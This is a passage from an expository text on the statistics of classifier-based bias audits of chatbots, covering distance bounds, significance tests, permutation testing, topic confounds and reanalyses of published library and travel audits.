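The order is the same as by margin, but the gaps between the results change. In percentage points, role in the library audit is more than ten points ahead of gender in the travel audit. On the common scale they are close, at 0.45 and 0.41, because a margin can reach 83.3 points with six groups but only 66.7 with three. (The roles were not perfectly balanced. Always guessing the most common one could have scored up to about 19% instead of 16.7%, which makes little difference to a result of 54.40%.)

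Each figure is only a minimum, so a higher one does not prove a larger distance. The travel itineraries may differ more by ethnicity than Claude's library replies do by role, if the travel classifier missed more of the difference.

The travel figures also combine results from three models. If each model contributed equally to the test, the overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on each model's replies, so at least one model must have reached that average. That model's itineraries differed by ethnicity by an average distance of 0.33 or more. The other two models' itineraries could have differed much less.

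### Why counting words cannot create a difference

All these classifiers worked on word counts, which leave out most of what makes a text readable. Accuracy above chance is still evidence that the responses differ between groups, but accuracy at chance is only weak evidence that they don't, because the difference may lie in what the counts leave out.

If we delete the greetings from the four library replies, two replies remain: "Try the catalogue", which goes to 50% of women and 40% of men, and "Try the archive", which goes to the rest. The distance falls from 0.30 to 0.10, and the best possible accuracy falls from 65% to 55%. Accuracy could not have risen, because any guess based on the shortened reply can also be made from the full one by deleting the greeting first. This is the data processing inequality, which *The matrix-vector complexity of Ax=b* states for total variation distance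 and any way of processing the data.

Word counts can completely hide a difference between replies. "Try the archive, not the catalogue" and "Try the catalogue, not the archive" have identical word counts. If a chatbot gave one answer to all the women and the other to all the men, the distance between the two groups' full replies would be 1, but the distance between their word counts would be 0.

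The first version of the travel audit shows a milder loss in real data. When its classifiers could use only grammatical words, the minimum distance fell from 0.33 to 0.04 for ethnicity and from 0.41 to 0.16 for gender. The itineraries, and therefore the differences in them, were unchanged.

The inequality concerns the best possible classifier. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011), a work on computer vision, concludes from it that simplifying the data first does not help an ideal classifier. It can help a real one, which has to learn from a limited number of examples and may learn a simpler pattern better. This is how a classifier using only the word "dear" could beat one using 120 words. But simplifying the replies still doesn't add any difference that wasn't already in them.

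The short proof in *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) assumes that the processing depends on the group only through the data. Careless masking can break this assumption. Suppose a model recommends the same museum of African American history to every user, and the auditor's script deletes the phrase "African American" only from replies to African American users. A classifier can then identify those users by the phrase's absence, even though the model treated everyone alike. A script that masks the same list of words in every reply cannot cause this problem.

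### What random assignment adds

A distance between two groups' replies shows that the replies differ, but not why. Identifying the cause depends on how users came to have their identity cues.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine-Learning Tests for Effects on Multiple Outcomes*, address the same problem in randomised economics trials. These trials measure many outcomes, and researchers who pick a few in advance may pick the wrong ones. When the US Congress funded the Moving to Opportunity housing experiment, it asked for a report on housing, employment and education, but some of the most important effects were on trauma and anxiety. Ludwig and colleagues therefore reverse the usual analysis and train a model to predict who received the treatment from all the outcomes at once. If the treatment was assigned at random, it affected the outcomes if and only if they predict the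 treatment better than a trivial guess would.

A classifier audit with random cues has the structure of a randomized experiment, in which the cue is the treatment and the words of the reply are the outcomes. The audit's classifier predicts the treatment from the outcomes. *ML-assisted Randomization Tests for Detecting Treatment Effects in A/B Experiments* (Guo, Lee and Toulis, 2025) uses the more familiar direction, predicting outcomes from the treatment. It compares the errors of two models, only one of which is given the treatment each participant received, such as which website design a customer saw.

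Random assignment makes the groups' requests alike on average except for the cue. So if the travel classifier's accuracy is truly above chance, the stated ethnicity must have changed the itineraries. Likewise, the line stating the patron's role must have changed the library replies.

If every request were sent twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's, and the replies were paired so that as many pairs as possible were identical, the share of pairs that still differed would equal the total variation distance, by the coupling lemma. So a distance of 0.10 means that changing the name would change at least one reply in ten, beyond the variation caused by the model choosing its words partly at random. In the travel audit, changing a traveller's stated ethnicity to one of the other three, picked at random, would change at least a third of the itineraries.

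Without random assignment, the calculation is the same, but this interpretation no longer holds. In a log of real conversations, women and men may ask about different things, so the distance can be large even if changing the name on a request would not change the reply. The distance then measures only an association between sex and the replies.

### Direction and harm

Even in a randomised audit, the classifier's accuracy does not show which group got the better replies or whether the difference harmed anyone. Two more invented assistants illustrate this. A library assistant opens 60% of its replies to women and 40% of its replies to men with "Dear", and the replies are otherwise the same. A travel assistant gets the visa rules right for 70% of women and 90% of men. The last row of the table swaps the travel assistant's treatment of women and men.

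| Difference | Women | Men | Distance | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply opens with "Dear" | 60% | 40% | 0.20 | 60% |
| Visa rules are right | 70% | 90% | 0.20 | 60% |
| Visa rules are right, groups swapped | 90% | 70% | 0.20 | 60% |

The best strategy for the library assistant is to guess "woman" after "Dear" and "man" otherwise, which is right for 60% of each group. The best strategy for the travel assistant is to guess "woman" when the visa rules are wrong and "man" otherwise, which is right for 30% of the women and 90% of the men, or 60% overall. The "Dear" harms nobody, but the visa mistakes could get travellers turned away at the border, and women get them three times as often as men.

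If the travel assistant swapped its treatment of the two groups, men would get three times as many wrong answers as women. A classifier trained on the new replies would learn the opposite rule and be just as accurate. The distance measures the size of a gap but not its direction, so an auditor who knows only that a classifier was 60% accurate cannot tell which group is worse off.

The distance also measures how often replies differ, not how much the difference matters. If a chatbot signed every reply to women "Best wishes" and every reply to men "Kind regards", the distance would be 1 and a classifier could be right every time. If a chatbot gave men and women the same medical advice, except that one in every hundred replies to women recommended a dangerous dose, the distance would be 0.01 and no classifier could be right more than 50.5% of the time.

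A distance of zero also does not guarantee that both groups are well served. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives examples of decisions that select equal shares of two groups and are still blatantly unfair. In one, an employer seeking the most talented applicants selects those who studied economics, unaware that in one group these are the wrong people. A travel assistant could make a similar mistake by recommending a country that criminalises homosexuality to both gay and straight travellers without a warning. A classifier could not distinguish the two groups' itineraries, even though only the gay travellers would risk arrest.

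## How can a real excess over chance be told from noise?

The minimum distances calculated so far treat each measured accuracy as the classifier's true accuracy. But the accuracy is measured on a limited number of test replies and depends partly on luck. A classifier that has learned nothing will still score above chance on roughly half of all test sets, so an auditor needs to know how far above chance it could score by luck alone.

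### How much an accuracy varies by luck

Suppose the model ignores the identity cue, so its replies contain no information about the user's group. Each guess is then right with probability c, the chance level, whatever the classifier does. Over n test replies, the number of right guesses follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n coin tosses. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured accuracy and chance, is

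√(c × (1 − c) / n)

For two groups and 2,500 test replies, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,500) = 0.01, or one percentage point. The table gives it in percentage points for three sizes of test set. A single run in the library audits has about 500 replies, the travel test set has 1,200, and the five library runs together have 2,500.

| Test replies | Two groups | Four groups | Six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
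| 500 | 2.24 | 1.94 | 1.67 |
| 1,200 | 1.44 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 2,500 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 |

If the responses carry no demographic signal, the classifier's accuracy will be within two standard errors of chance about 95% of the time. The p-value is the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the measured one. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

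Neuroscientists often train classifiers on brain recordings and have learned to be careful with small test sets. *Machine learning classification of active viewing of pain and non-pain images* uses a binomial method proposed by Combrisson and Jerbi (2015) to show that, with 200 test items and two classes, accuracy must exceed 56% to be significant at the 5% level and 61% at the 0.1% level. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports Combrisson and Jerbi's finding that, on small data sets, various classifiers can reach 70% accuracy on two classes even when the labels are meaningless.

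The library and travel audits are larger, but they still have few replies for comparing subgroups. Comparing Black women with White women in a library corpus, for instance, would leave about 417 of the 2,500 replies and a standard error of 2.4 points. Wang and colleagues cite the need for larger samples as a reason their 2026 audit does not test combinations of sex and race.

The travel audit is the easiest to check because the binomial formula applies directly: Ren and colleagues tested on a single held-out fifth of the responses and drew each traveller's ethnicity at random. The figures that follow are recalculated from the published percentages, assuming 1,200 test responses, and do not appear in the study.

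In the 2024 version, Ren and colleagues wrote that the function-word accuracy for ethnicity, 27.92%, "approached the random chance threshold". The classifier was right 335 times, compared with the 300 expected from guessing. The standard error is 15, so the result is 2.3 standard errors above chance, and guessing would do at least this well about once in 90 tries. This is moderate evidence that the models' phrasing varied with ethnicity, and Ren and colleagues were wrong to treat it as a null result. The other three travel results are clearly above chance, by 8 standard errors for the function-word result for gender and by about 20 for both full-text results.

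### The classifier as a two-sample test

The underlying problem is two-sample testing, which means deciding whether two collections of data came from the same distribution. Many classical tests work well only when each item is a single number, which rules out texts. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) study an alternative, which is to train a classifier to tell the two collections apart and compare its held-out accuracy with the binomial distribution. A classifier audit of two groups uses the same procedure.

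In trials on papers from a machine-learning conference, a small neural network always detected the difference between collections of papers on different subjects, such as Bayesian methods and neuroscience, using between 138 and 394 test items. When both collections consisted of Bayesian papers, it reported a difference in only 0.2% of trials.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a difference that exists. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power is approximately

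Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability using the normal distribution, and z is the number of standard errors needed for significance (1.64 for a 5% test that only looks for accuracy above chance). With 500 test replies, an auditor would detect a true accuracy of 55% about 72% of the time, but a true accuracy of 52% only 23% of the time. With 2,500, these figures rise to over 99% and 64%.

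The formula also implies a trade-off between training and testing. Training on more replies usually makes the classifier more accurate, which raises ε, but leaves fewer replies for testing. Cross-validation uses every reply for both purposes in turn, but it complicates the statistics.

### What a more direct test would gain

Accuracy discards information about how confident the classifier is in each guess. In the library example from the first section, the classifier gave one reply a 93% probability of having gone to a woman, but a probability of 51% would have counted the same. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) proposes using the probabilities themselves, because the odds they imply are proportional to the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable a reply is in one group than in the other.

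Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues (2016), in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection*, compared tests based on classifier accuracy with tests that directly measure the distance between the two groups' averages. In simulations with 40 observations of 23 variables each, the direct tests detected a real difference more often, partly because accuracy on 40 observations can take only about 40 values. This limitation matters much less with 2,500 observations.

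It is less certain how much more data a classifier test generally needs than a direct test. Rosenblatt and colleagues calculated, from an early draft by other statisticians, that it needs at least 6.3 times as much. The revised version of that draft, *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2016), puts the relative efficiency at about 0.56, which means about 1.8 times as much data. Both figures are for bell-shaped data whose averages differ, which word counts do not closely resemble.

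Llama-3.1's library replies illustrate the loss. With about 1,250 replies to each sex, the gap between women and men in how often the greeting includes "dear" is 9 standard errors, while the classifier's accuracy for sex is only 5 standard errors above chance. Wang and colleagues found "dear" by searching through 120 words, but a gap of 9 standard errors is far too large for such a search to explain.

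To test for a difference in the use of "dear", an auditor has to know to count that word. Kim and colleagues recommend a direct test when researchers can specify the difference they are looking for, and a classifier when the data are plentiful and structured but the difference is hard to specify in advance. Open-ended replies usually fit the second case.

### The library audits' t-test

Wang and colleagues do not compare their accuracies with the binomial distribution. Their cross-validation produces five accuracies for each classifier, one per run of about 500 replies, and they apply a one-sample t-test to the five:

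t = (mean accuracy − chance level) / (s / √5)

Here s is the standard deviation of the five accuracies, so the t-test estimates the noise from how much they differ, whereas the binomial formula calculates it from the number of replies.

Five accuracies give only a rough estimate of the spread. They leave four degrees of freedom, and s can easily be anywhere from a third to 1.7 times the true spread. The t-test compensates by requiring a much larger difference from chance. At the 2025 audit's significance threshold of 0.0028, a result must be about 6.6 estimated standard errors from chance, compared with 3.0 if the standard error were known. For race, a classifier's true accuracy would have to be about five points above chance for the t-test to flag it even half the time.

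The t-test also assumes that the five accuracies are independent, but each classifier trains on four of the five runs, so any two classifiers share three runs, or 1,500 of their 2,000 training replies. If an oddity in a shared run pushes several accuracies in the same direction, they will be too close together and s will be too small. In 2004, Yoshua Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved that no formula based on the results of a single cross-validation gives an unbiased estimate of its variance for every kind of data. The overlap can make a chance result look more precise than it is, even though the t-test's high bar makes it likely to miss real differences.

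### Correcting for many tests

The threshold is 0.0028 rather than 0.05 because it corrects for 18 tests. If a researcher runs 18 independent tests at the 5% level and no real effect exists, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^18, or about 60%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the probability of any false alarm at 5% or less even if the tests are related. It is stricter than necessary when tests are closely related, as they are when three classifiers are applied to the same replies.

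In the 2025 audit, Wang and colleagues count 36 comparisons for each attribute, from six models, three classifiers and two sets of words (content words and function words), but they divide 0.05 by 18. Dividing by 36 would have given a threshold of 0.0014. The 2026 audit divides 0.05 by nine, for three models and three classifiers in one setting, which gives a threshold of 0.0056.

### Recalculating the library results

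The 2025 audit gives a 95% confidence interval for each mean accuracy, from which the t-value and p-value can be calculated. The table lists these values for five results, along with each margin in binomial standard errors. All columns after the margin, except the last, are recalculations that assume the published intervals are ordinary t-intervals.

| Result | Margin (points) | t | p-value | Binomial standard errors | Flagged in the audit |
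|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, Llama-3.1, logistic regression | 1.93 | 5.3 | 0.006 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Race, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decision trees | 2.33 | 2.8 | 0.049 | 3.1 | No |
| Sex, Llama-3.1, logistic regression | 5.00 | 10.1 | 0.0006 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Role, Gemma-2, neural network | 6.33 | 5.0 | 0.008 | 8.5 | Yes |
| Role, Ministral, neural network | 4.61 | 3.7 | 0.020 | 6.2 | No |

For race, Wang and colleagues flagged Llama-3.1's margin of 1.93 points over chance but not Claude's margin of 2.33, although both come from 2,500 replies with the same chance level. Llama-3.1 was flagged because its accuracy varied less across the five runs. Its standard deviation was about 0.8 points, compared with about 1.9 for Claude, and binomial variation alone would produce about 1.7. Unless something made Llama-3.1's runs unusually consistent, its five noisy accuracies fell close together by chance.

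Llama-3.1's race result also seems to miss the audit's stated threshold of 0.0028. Its p-value is about 0.006, and the result for role on Gemma-2's replies misses by more. A one-sided test, which only looks for accuracies above chance, would halve the p-values to about 0.0030 and 0.0038, still above the threshold. The audit's asterisks are consistent with a two-sided threshold between 0.008 and 0.02, so Wang and colleagues may have applied a different correction from the one they describe.

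None of this undermines the audit's main findings about sex and role. The result for sex passes every version of the threshold, including 0.0014. The t-test did not flag the role result for Ministral, but the difference is probably real. The figure of 6.2 standard errors is somewhat too high because the six roles were not perfectly balanced. Always guessing the most common role could score at most about 19%, and Ministral's result is still nearly three standard errors above that.

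### The permutation test

A permutation test directly measures how accurate a classifier can be by chance, so it needs neither the binomial formula nor the t-test. Rosenblatt and colleagues describe the general procedure, which works as follows for a library audit.

1. Run the audit as usual and record the accuracy.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the replies, leaving the text alone. A reply that went to a woman may now carry the label "male".
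3. Repeat the whole analysis with the shuffled labels, including the training of all five classifiers, and record the new accuracy.
4. Do this many times, say 1,000.
5. Count how many of the shuffled accuracies are at least as high as the real one. The p-value is that number plus one, divided by the number of shuffles plus one. (Adding one counts the real labelling as one of the possible shuffles and prevents a p-value of zero.)

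The ten invented replies in the first section are few enough for a similar test by hand, using a simpler statistic than accuracy. Three of the ten contain "gladly", and all three went to women, who received five of the replies. If the labels were shuffled at random, the probability that all three would land on women is 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8, or 1 in 12. This gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the pattern could easily be luck.

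The permutation test is valid because the names were assigned at random. If the model ignored the user's name, its replies would have been the same under any other assignment, so the real labelling is just one shuffle among many, and the classifier's accuracy on it is no more likely to be high than on any other. Overlap between training sets doesn't invalidate the test, because the sets overlap in the same way in every shuffle. Kim and colleagues point out that permutation keeps false alarms at the chosen rate for any classifier and any sample size.

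The shuffling has to match how the audit assigned its cues. Wang and colleagues gave each demographic group 41 or 42 replies in every run, so an auditor should shuffle within runs. In the German résumé study, each of the 40 names appears on many résumés, and résumés written for the same name may resemble each other for reasons unrelated to gender. An auditor studying gender would do better to shuffle the genders among the 40 names, keeping each name's résumés together.

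The main drawback of shuffling is computing time. With 1,000 shuffles and five folds, an auditor has to train 5,000 classifiers for every result, though a logistic regression on 120 words takes only a fraction of a second to train. Stricter thresholds also require more shuffles. The smallest possible p-value after 300 shuffles is 1/301, or 0.0033, so a threshold of 0.0028 requires at least about 360, and several thousand would be better.

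### A racial difference the follow-up may have missed

In the 2026 audit, the decision trees guessed the race assigned to public library patrons from Ministral's replies with accuracy 3.09 points above chance. Wang and colleagues report that this excess was not significant and conclude that they found no compelling evidence of differences by race.

The result looks much stronger under the binomial formula. An accuracy of 19.76% means 494 correct answers out of 2,500, while guessing would average 417, with a standard error of about 19. The margin is therefore 4.1 standard errors (again a recalculation). Chance would produce a margin this large less than once in 10,000 tries, and multiplying that probability by the 36 tests in the 2026 audit still gives a p-value of about 0.001. The t-test could easily miss such a result. If the five accuracies varied as much as the binomial formula predicts,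 t would be about 3.9, well below the 5.4 needed to pass the 2026 threshold.

The binomial figure is only approximate here, because cross-validation makes the guesses depend on one another. Each reply is tested once and used for training four times, so a single odd reply can affect guesses about many others. In *MVPA 7*, the US National Institute of Mental Health teaches brain-imaging researchers to use a permutation test when they cross-validate and a binomial test when they don't. *Machine learning and EEG can classify passive viewing of discrete categories*, however, treats the binomial method as comparable to permutation with about 100 samples or more.

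Ministral's margin would be only two standard errors above chance if the true standard error were about twice the binomial one, which seems unlikely but not impossible. The other two classifiers also scored above chance, by 1.65 and 1.37 points. This is mildly encouraging but not independent confirmation, because they classified the same replies. Wang and colleagues have put their code and analysis files online, so a permutation test could settle the question. Until someone runs one, "no compelling evidence" is too confident a description of this result.

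### The race result that disappeared

Wang and colleagues flagged only one racial difference in 2025, in Llama-3.1's academic replies. In the 2026 audit, the logistic regression's margin over chance for race on those replies fell from 1.93 points to 0.53, which is less than one standard error.

How to read the drop depends partly on whether the two papers used the same replies, and Wang and colleagues never say whether they reused them. The matching average lengths described earlier suggest that they did, and one version of the follow-up repeats the 2025 regression coefficient for "dear" (−7.91). But the papers word one of the three academic questions differently. The 2025 patron asks the librarian to send copies of articles, while the 2026 patron asks for help finding articles or books.

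A cautious reader would disregard this result, which is fragile whether Wang and colleagues reanalyzed the same replies or generated new ones. If the replies were the same, the racial difference depended on how they were analyzed. If the replies were new, the drop of 1.4 points between two samples of 2,500 is only about 1.3 standard errors, which is ordinary sampling variation, and the second sample shows no sign of a difference. The 2025 audit had already failed to find any single word behind the result.

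### Significant but unimportant

A larger test set makes smaller margins statistically significant without making them more important. Suppose a classifier's true accuracy for two groups is 51%. With 500 test replies, the one-point margin is less than half a standard error and hard to tell from noise. With 10,000 it is two standard errors, and with a million it is twenty. The model's replies to the two groups differ by the same amount in all three cases, and the accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.02.

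*Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy* (2014) points out that neuroscience researchers sometimes treat an accuracy significantly above chance as a high accuracy, although a true accuracy of 51% can also be significant. Bias audits are even more prone to this mistake because larger samples make small effects easier to detect, and it is cheap to generate another ten thousand chatbot replies, whereas a brain-imaging laboratory has to recruit more volunteers.

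Even if a permutation test confirmed that Ministral's replies differ by race, the classifier's margin over chance would imply only that the average distance between racial groups is at least about 0.04.

An auditor can avoid reading too much into statistical significance by deciding beforehand how large an excess over chance would matter and then collecting enough replies to measure it. Measuring a two-group classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 9,600 test replies when the accuracy is near 50%. That is nearly four times as many as the library audits collected for each model in each setting.

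## Can topic, prompt wording or repeated identity words produce the accuracy?

Topic, prompt wording and repeated identity words can all produce the accuracy. A significance test rules out only luck. A classifier can reliably beat chance because of a confound, a factor linked to both the group and the response that lets the classifier succeed even though the group itself changed nothing. Topic is the main confound in logs of real conversations, and assigning the identity cue at random removes it. Random assignment does not help when a travel assistant greets its user as "a young African American woman", because the classifier can identify the group from the greeting.

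### Topic

Suppose an auditor takes one conversation from each of 1,000 women and 1,000 men in a chatbot's logs. Most of the women wanted help with writing, and most of the men wanted technical help.

| Topic | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 700 | 300 |
| Technical help | 300 | 700 |

The chatbot ignores sex, so women and men who ask about the same topic get replies from the same distribution. But a classifier can easily tell a reply about a cover letter from a reply about an error message. If it guesses "woman" whenever the reply is about writing and "man" whenever it is about technology, it is right 700 times on each topic, or 1,400 times out of 2,000. This 70% accuracy implies a total variation distance of at least 0.40 between the replies to women and the replies to men. The replies do differ that much overall, but only because women and men ask different questions.

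An auditor can expose the problem by testing one topic at a time and balancing the groups. Of the 1,000 replies about writing, 700 went to women, so a classifier that always guesses "woman" is still 70% accurate. Averaging its accuracy over the two groups gives 50%, as does randomly discarding 400 of the women's replies to leave 300 for each group.

Field and Tsvetkov (2020) faced this problem in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias* when they trained a classifier to predict the gender of a politician or celebrity from Facebook comments addressed to them. Among members of the US Congress, the words most typical of women's posts included "sexual" and "assault", while "Obamacare" and "Iran" were typical of men's. A classifier could therefore learn that comments with sexual language usually go to women, even if the commenters were only discussing a post about sexual assault.

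### Designs that remove the effect of topic

The simplest remedy is for researchers to write the prompts themselves and draw the topic independently of the cue. In the library audits, each of the three questions was equally likely whatever the patron's name. With about 1,250 replies to each sex, the share of any one question will still typically differ by about two percentage points between women and men by chance. A classifier may learn this imbalance from its training replies, but the held-out replies have their own chance imbalance, so on average this doesn't raise the classifier's accuracy.

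An auditor can give every name exactly the same real questions by replaying stored messages. Eloundou and colleagues took the first message of stored ChatGPT conversations and generated new replies to it under different user names. This was possible because ChatGPT stores the name separately from the message. They could not replay whole conversations, because a user's second message depends on the first reply. If a classifier is trained on such data, all replies to the same message should be in the same set, either training or test.

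If replaying is impossible, the auditor can stratify (compare women and men within each topic) or use a permutation test that shuffles the labels only within topics. In the example, every such shuffle still leaves 700 "female" labels on the replies about writing and 300 on the replies about technology. The classifier would still reach about 70% on the shuffled data, so the real 70% would be no higher than expected from topic alone. Shuffling across topics would give about 50%, and the real result would wrongly look like strong evidence of unequal treatment.

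Both methods depend on how finely the auditor divides the topics. If the women with technical questions mostly ask about spreadsheets and the men mostly ask about servers, a classifier can still beat 50% within "technical help". Finer topics reduce this problem but leave fewer replies in each. Some conversations may not fit any category. The 66 tasks that Eloundou and colleagues identified, such as debugging code or writing a cover letter, cover only about a third of the prompts.

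Field and Tsvetkov used propensity matching, which does not need a list of topics.

1. They trained a model to estimate, from each post alone, the probability that a woman wrote it.
2. They paired each woman's post with the man's post whose probability was closest, and discarded posts without a close enough partner.
3. They kept equal numbers of comments on the two posts in each pair.

Matched posts need not be about the same subject. They only have to be equally typical of a woman, which is enough to stop the subject from predicting gender. (A post asking "Do I look ok?" drops out if only women write such posts.)

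The published accuracies fall sharply after matching, but they are misleading because the test sets had unequal numbers of comments to men and women. Men received 82% of the test comments to politicians and 35.9% of those to public figures. The table therefore also gives the average of the accuracy on comments to women and the accuracy on comments to men, which would be 50% for guessing. These averages are calculated from the published accuracies, gender shares and F1 scores, which measure how well the classifier finds comments addressed to women.

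| Classifier | Politicians: accuracy | Politicians: average over both genders | Public figures: accuracy | Public figures: average over both genders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses the more common gender | 82% | 50% | 64.1% | 50% |
| No adjustment | 73.2% | about 53% | 63.8% | about 56% |
| Matched posts | 46.7% | about 52% | 56.0% | about 53% |
| Matched posts, individual traits suppressed | 51.4% | about 53% | 59.7% | about 57% |

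For politicians, the fall in accuracy from 73.2% to 46.7% overstates how much signal matching removed. The unadjusted classifier already did worse than always guessing "man", and was only about three points above chance on the fairer measure. Matching removed more than half of the margin above chance in both data sets.

The last row adds a correction for traits of individual people. Nine female tennis players received 184,000 of the comments and the one male player received 29,000, so a classifier could use "tennis" as a sign of a woman. Field and Tsvetkov trained a second network to predict whom a comment addressed from the classifier's internal signals, and trained the classifier to make that network fail. This raised the average again, which suggests that the classifier had been relying on details about particular people that did not carry over to others. But there were only 105 public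 figures, and only some of them were in the test set, so differences of a few points could depend on who those people were.

### When adjusting for topic hides unequal treatment

Adjusting for topic can hide bias, because a chatbot may infer who the user is from the question and treat the user accordingly. Suppose the chatbot in the example assumes that anyone with a technical question is a man and gives an expert answer. It assumes that anyone who wants help with writing is a woman and gives a simplified answer. Then 70% of the women get simplified answers, compared with 30% of the men. Women and men who ask about the same topic get the same treatment, so stratifying, matching and replaying would all miss this difference.

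Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that their method, swapping names, cannot detect bias that works through differences in what groups write about or how they write.

Whether chatbots do this is partly an open question. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as what to know before going on a cruise, and asked each model to infer the asker's gender, race, socioeconomic status, location and education. They had removed questions with explicit demographic markers, so the right response was to decline. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined.

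A model's guesses about the user's identity can turn topic into unequal treatment only if they vary with the question. The models nearly always guessed "White", so their guesses about race hardly varied. Their guesses about gender varied more. GPT-4.1 Mini guessed that the user was a man for 157 questions and a woman for 53, and across the models, guesses tended to be "man" for software questions and "woman" for questions about care or education. However, the prompt instructed the models to guess, so the study measures what they infer when asked. When Panda and colleagues added an instruction to abstain, guesses about gender and race almost disappeared.

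Their evidence that such guesses affect ordinary answers is doubtful. For three models, they compared the answer to the plain question with answers written for a man and for a woman. They conclude that the plain answer was closer to the version for the gender the model had guessed. Where GPT-4.1 Mini had guessed "man", for example, the average distance was 0.93 to the man's version and 0.96 to the woman's. But on the usual scale, two answers to the same question should have a distance near 0 and a similarity near 1. The figures look like similarities mislabeled as distances, which would mean the plain answers were closer to the version for the other gender. Either way, the gaps are only 0.01 to 0.03.

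Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, offer better evidence from the internal activations of four open models. They wrote 2,500 conversations in which users stated their gender, race and class, and trained linear probes to read these traits from the activations. They then applied the same probes to conversations in which a user mentioned only a name, a job or a hobby. In the three larger models, the gender score for an occupation correlated with the share of women in that occupation in the United States, with coefficients between 0.79 and 0.87. So when a user mentions being a nurse or a plumber, these models also represent a probable gender internally.

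Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also tested whether such cues change advice. They gave GPT-5 a stored note that the user practised a certain sport, then asked it to choose between two jobs, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. They report that GPT-5 recommended the male job in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men and in 62.5% when it was associated with women. A chart caption suggests that the second figure may instead count recommendations of the female job, which would widen the gap from 20 points to 45. When users stated their gender, GPT-5 declined to choose in more than 98% of cases. An audit would have missed this difference if it stated gender in the prompt or compared only women and men who practised the same sport.

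The experiment shows that a detail with little relevance to the question can shift GPT-5's answer along gendered lines. It does not quite prove that GPT-5 inferred a gender, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could not probe its internal signals and some sports might suggest a taste for physical or outdoor work, which is relevant to the choice of job.

An auditor with conversation logs should therefore report the accuracy both with and without an adjustment for topic. The unadjusted figure reflects everything that makes women's and men's replies differ, including the questions they ask. The adjusted figure shows whether replies differ for people who ask the same thing. If the unadjusted accuracy is high and the adjusted accuracy is at chance, the auditor still has to find out whether the chatbot serves one group's usual topics worse. The auditor can test more directly whether the chatbot infers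 a user's demographic group by replaying the same question with different hints about the user, such as dialect or hobbies stored in the chatbot's memory.

### Replies that restate who the user is

A travel assistant could open every itinerary with "As an Asian traveller" or "As a Hispanic traveller", matching the identity cue in the prompt, and then give everyone the same three-day plan for New York. A classifier would identify the group every time from the opening phrase. The cue would have changed the replies, but the classifier's accuracy would not show whether the advice differed.

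The printed example in the travel audit has an opening of this kind. The masking by Ren and colleagues also left some identity words in the text. The word with the largest weight for women was "female". "Gentleman" and "male" were the strongest positive signs for men, and "lgbtq" was the third strongest for the gender minority group. Ren and colleagues explain that the models used these words interchangeably with the group labels. "Black" was also among the top twenty words for African American users.

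By a rough calculation, leftover words alone could account for the entire result for gender if about four in ten itineraries still contained one that revealed the user's gender with certainty. Suppose a fraction f of the itineraries contained such a word, and the classifier could only guess among three genders for the rest. Its accuracy would be f + (1 − f)/3, which equals the published 60.83% when f is about 0.41. Ren and colleagues do not report how many itineraries contained such a word.

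Leftover identity words seem to explain only part of the accuracy. In the first version of the audit, the function-word classifier could not use "female" or "gentleman", but it still predicted gender clearly better than chance. For ethnicity, "soul", "Harlem", "Chinatown" and "Mexican" had much larger weights than "black", so that result depends much less on restated identity.

Masking more words can also remove evidence of bias. "Female" may occur in "as a female traveller", which restates the prompt, or in "a female-only hostel", which is a recommendation. Deleting "Chinese" everywhere would remove a label for the user but also hide that the assistant sends Asian travellers to Chinese restaurants. A safer method is to remove the sentences that address or describe the user, then run the classifier separately on the list of recommended places. After a first run, the auditor can also check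 the most heavily weighted words, mask any that only name the group, and retrain the classifier. Reporting the accuracy before and after masking shows how much those words contributed.

In the library follow-up, Wang and colleagues did not mask patrons' names when the model repeated them. Hardly any name could have been common enough to enter the vocabulary, which had only 50 common words, because there were thousands of possible names. An auditor using a full vocabulary would have to mask them, since a name like "Sarah" indicates the patron's sex.

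Responses can also repeat the identity stated in a prompt in forms that no list of group labels would catch. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get*, Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) asked two models to solve 1,055 programming problems for developers described by nationality (Brazilian, Indian or Spanish), gender (man, woman or non-binary) and seniority (junior or senior). These details were irrelevant to the problems. The table gives the share of final responses that contained each kind of identity marker.

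| Marker | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Culturally specific greeting, such as "Olá" or "Namaste" | 65.4% | 0.1% at most |
| Four or more words in the developer's native language | 32.5% | 25.3% |
| Reference to experience | 24.9% | 0.1% |
| Reference to gender | 9.5% | 0.9% |
| Reference to nationality | 8.6% | 16.7% |

A classifier trained on Gemini's responses could often identify a Brazilian developer from the greeting, even if the auditor deleted every "Brazil" and "Brazilian". In this setting, the auditor can fix the problem fairly easily by removing the surrounding text and the comments and classifying only the code.

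Repeating a user's identity in the response can also distort direct measures of quality. Gemini's code scored lower on a standard maintainability index for every developer description than when the prompt gave no description. The index depends partly on the number of lines, and Gupta and colleagues warn that text in the developer's native language could have affected the scores.

### Prompt wording

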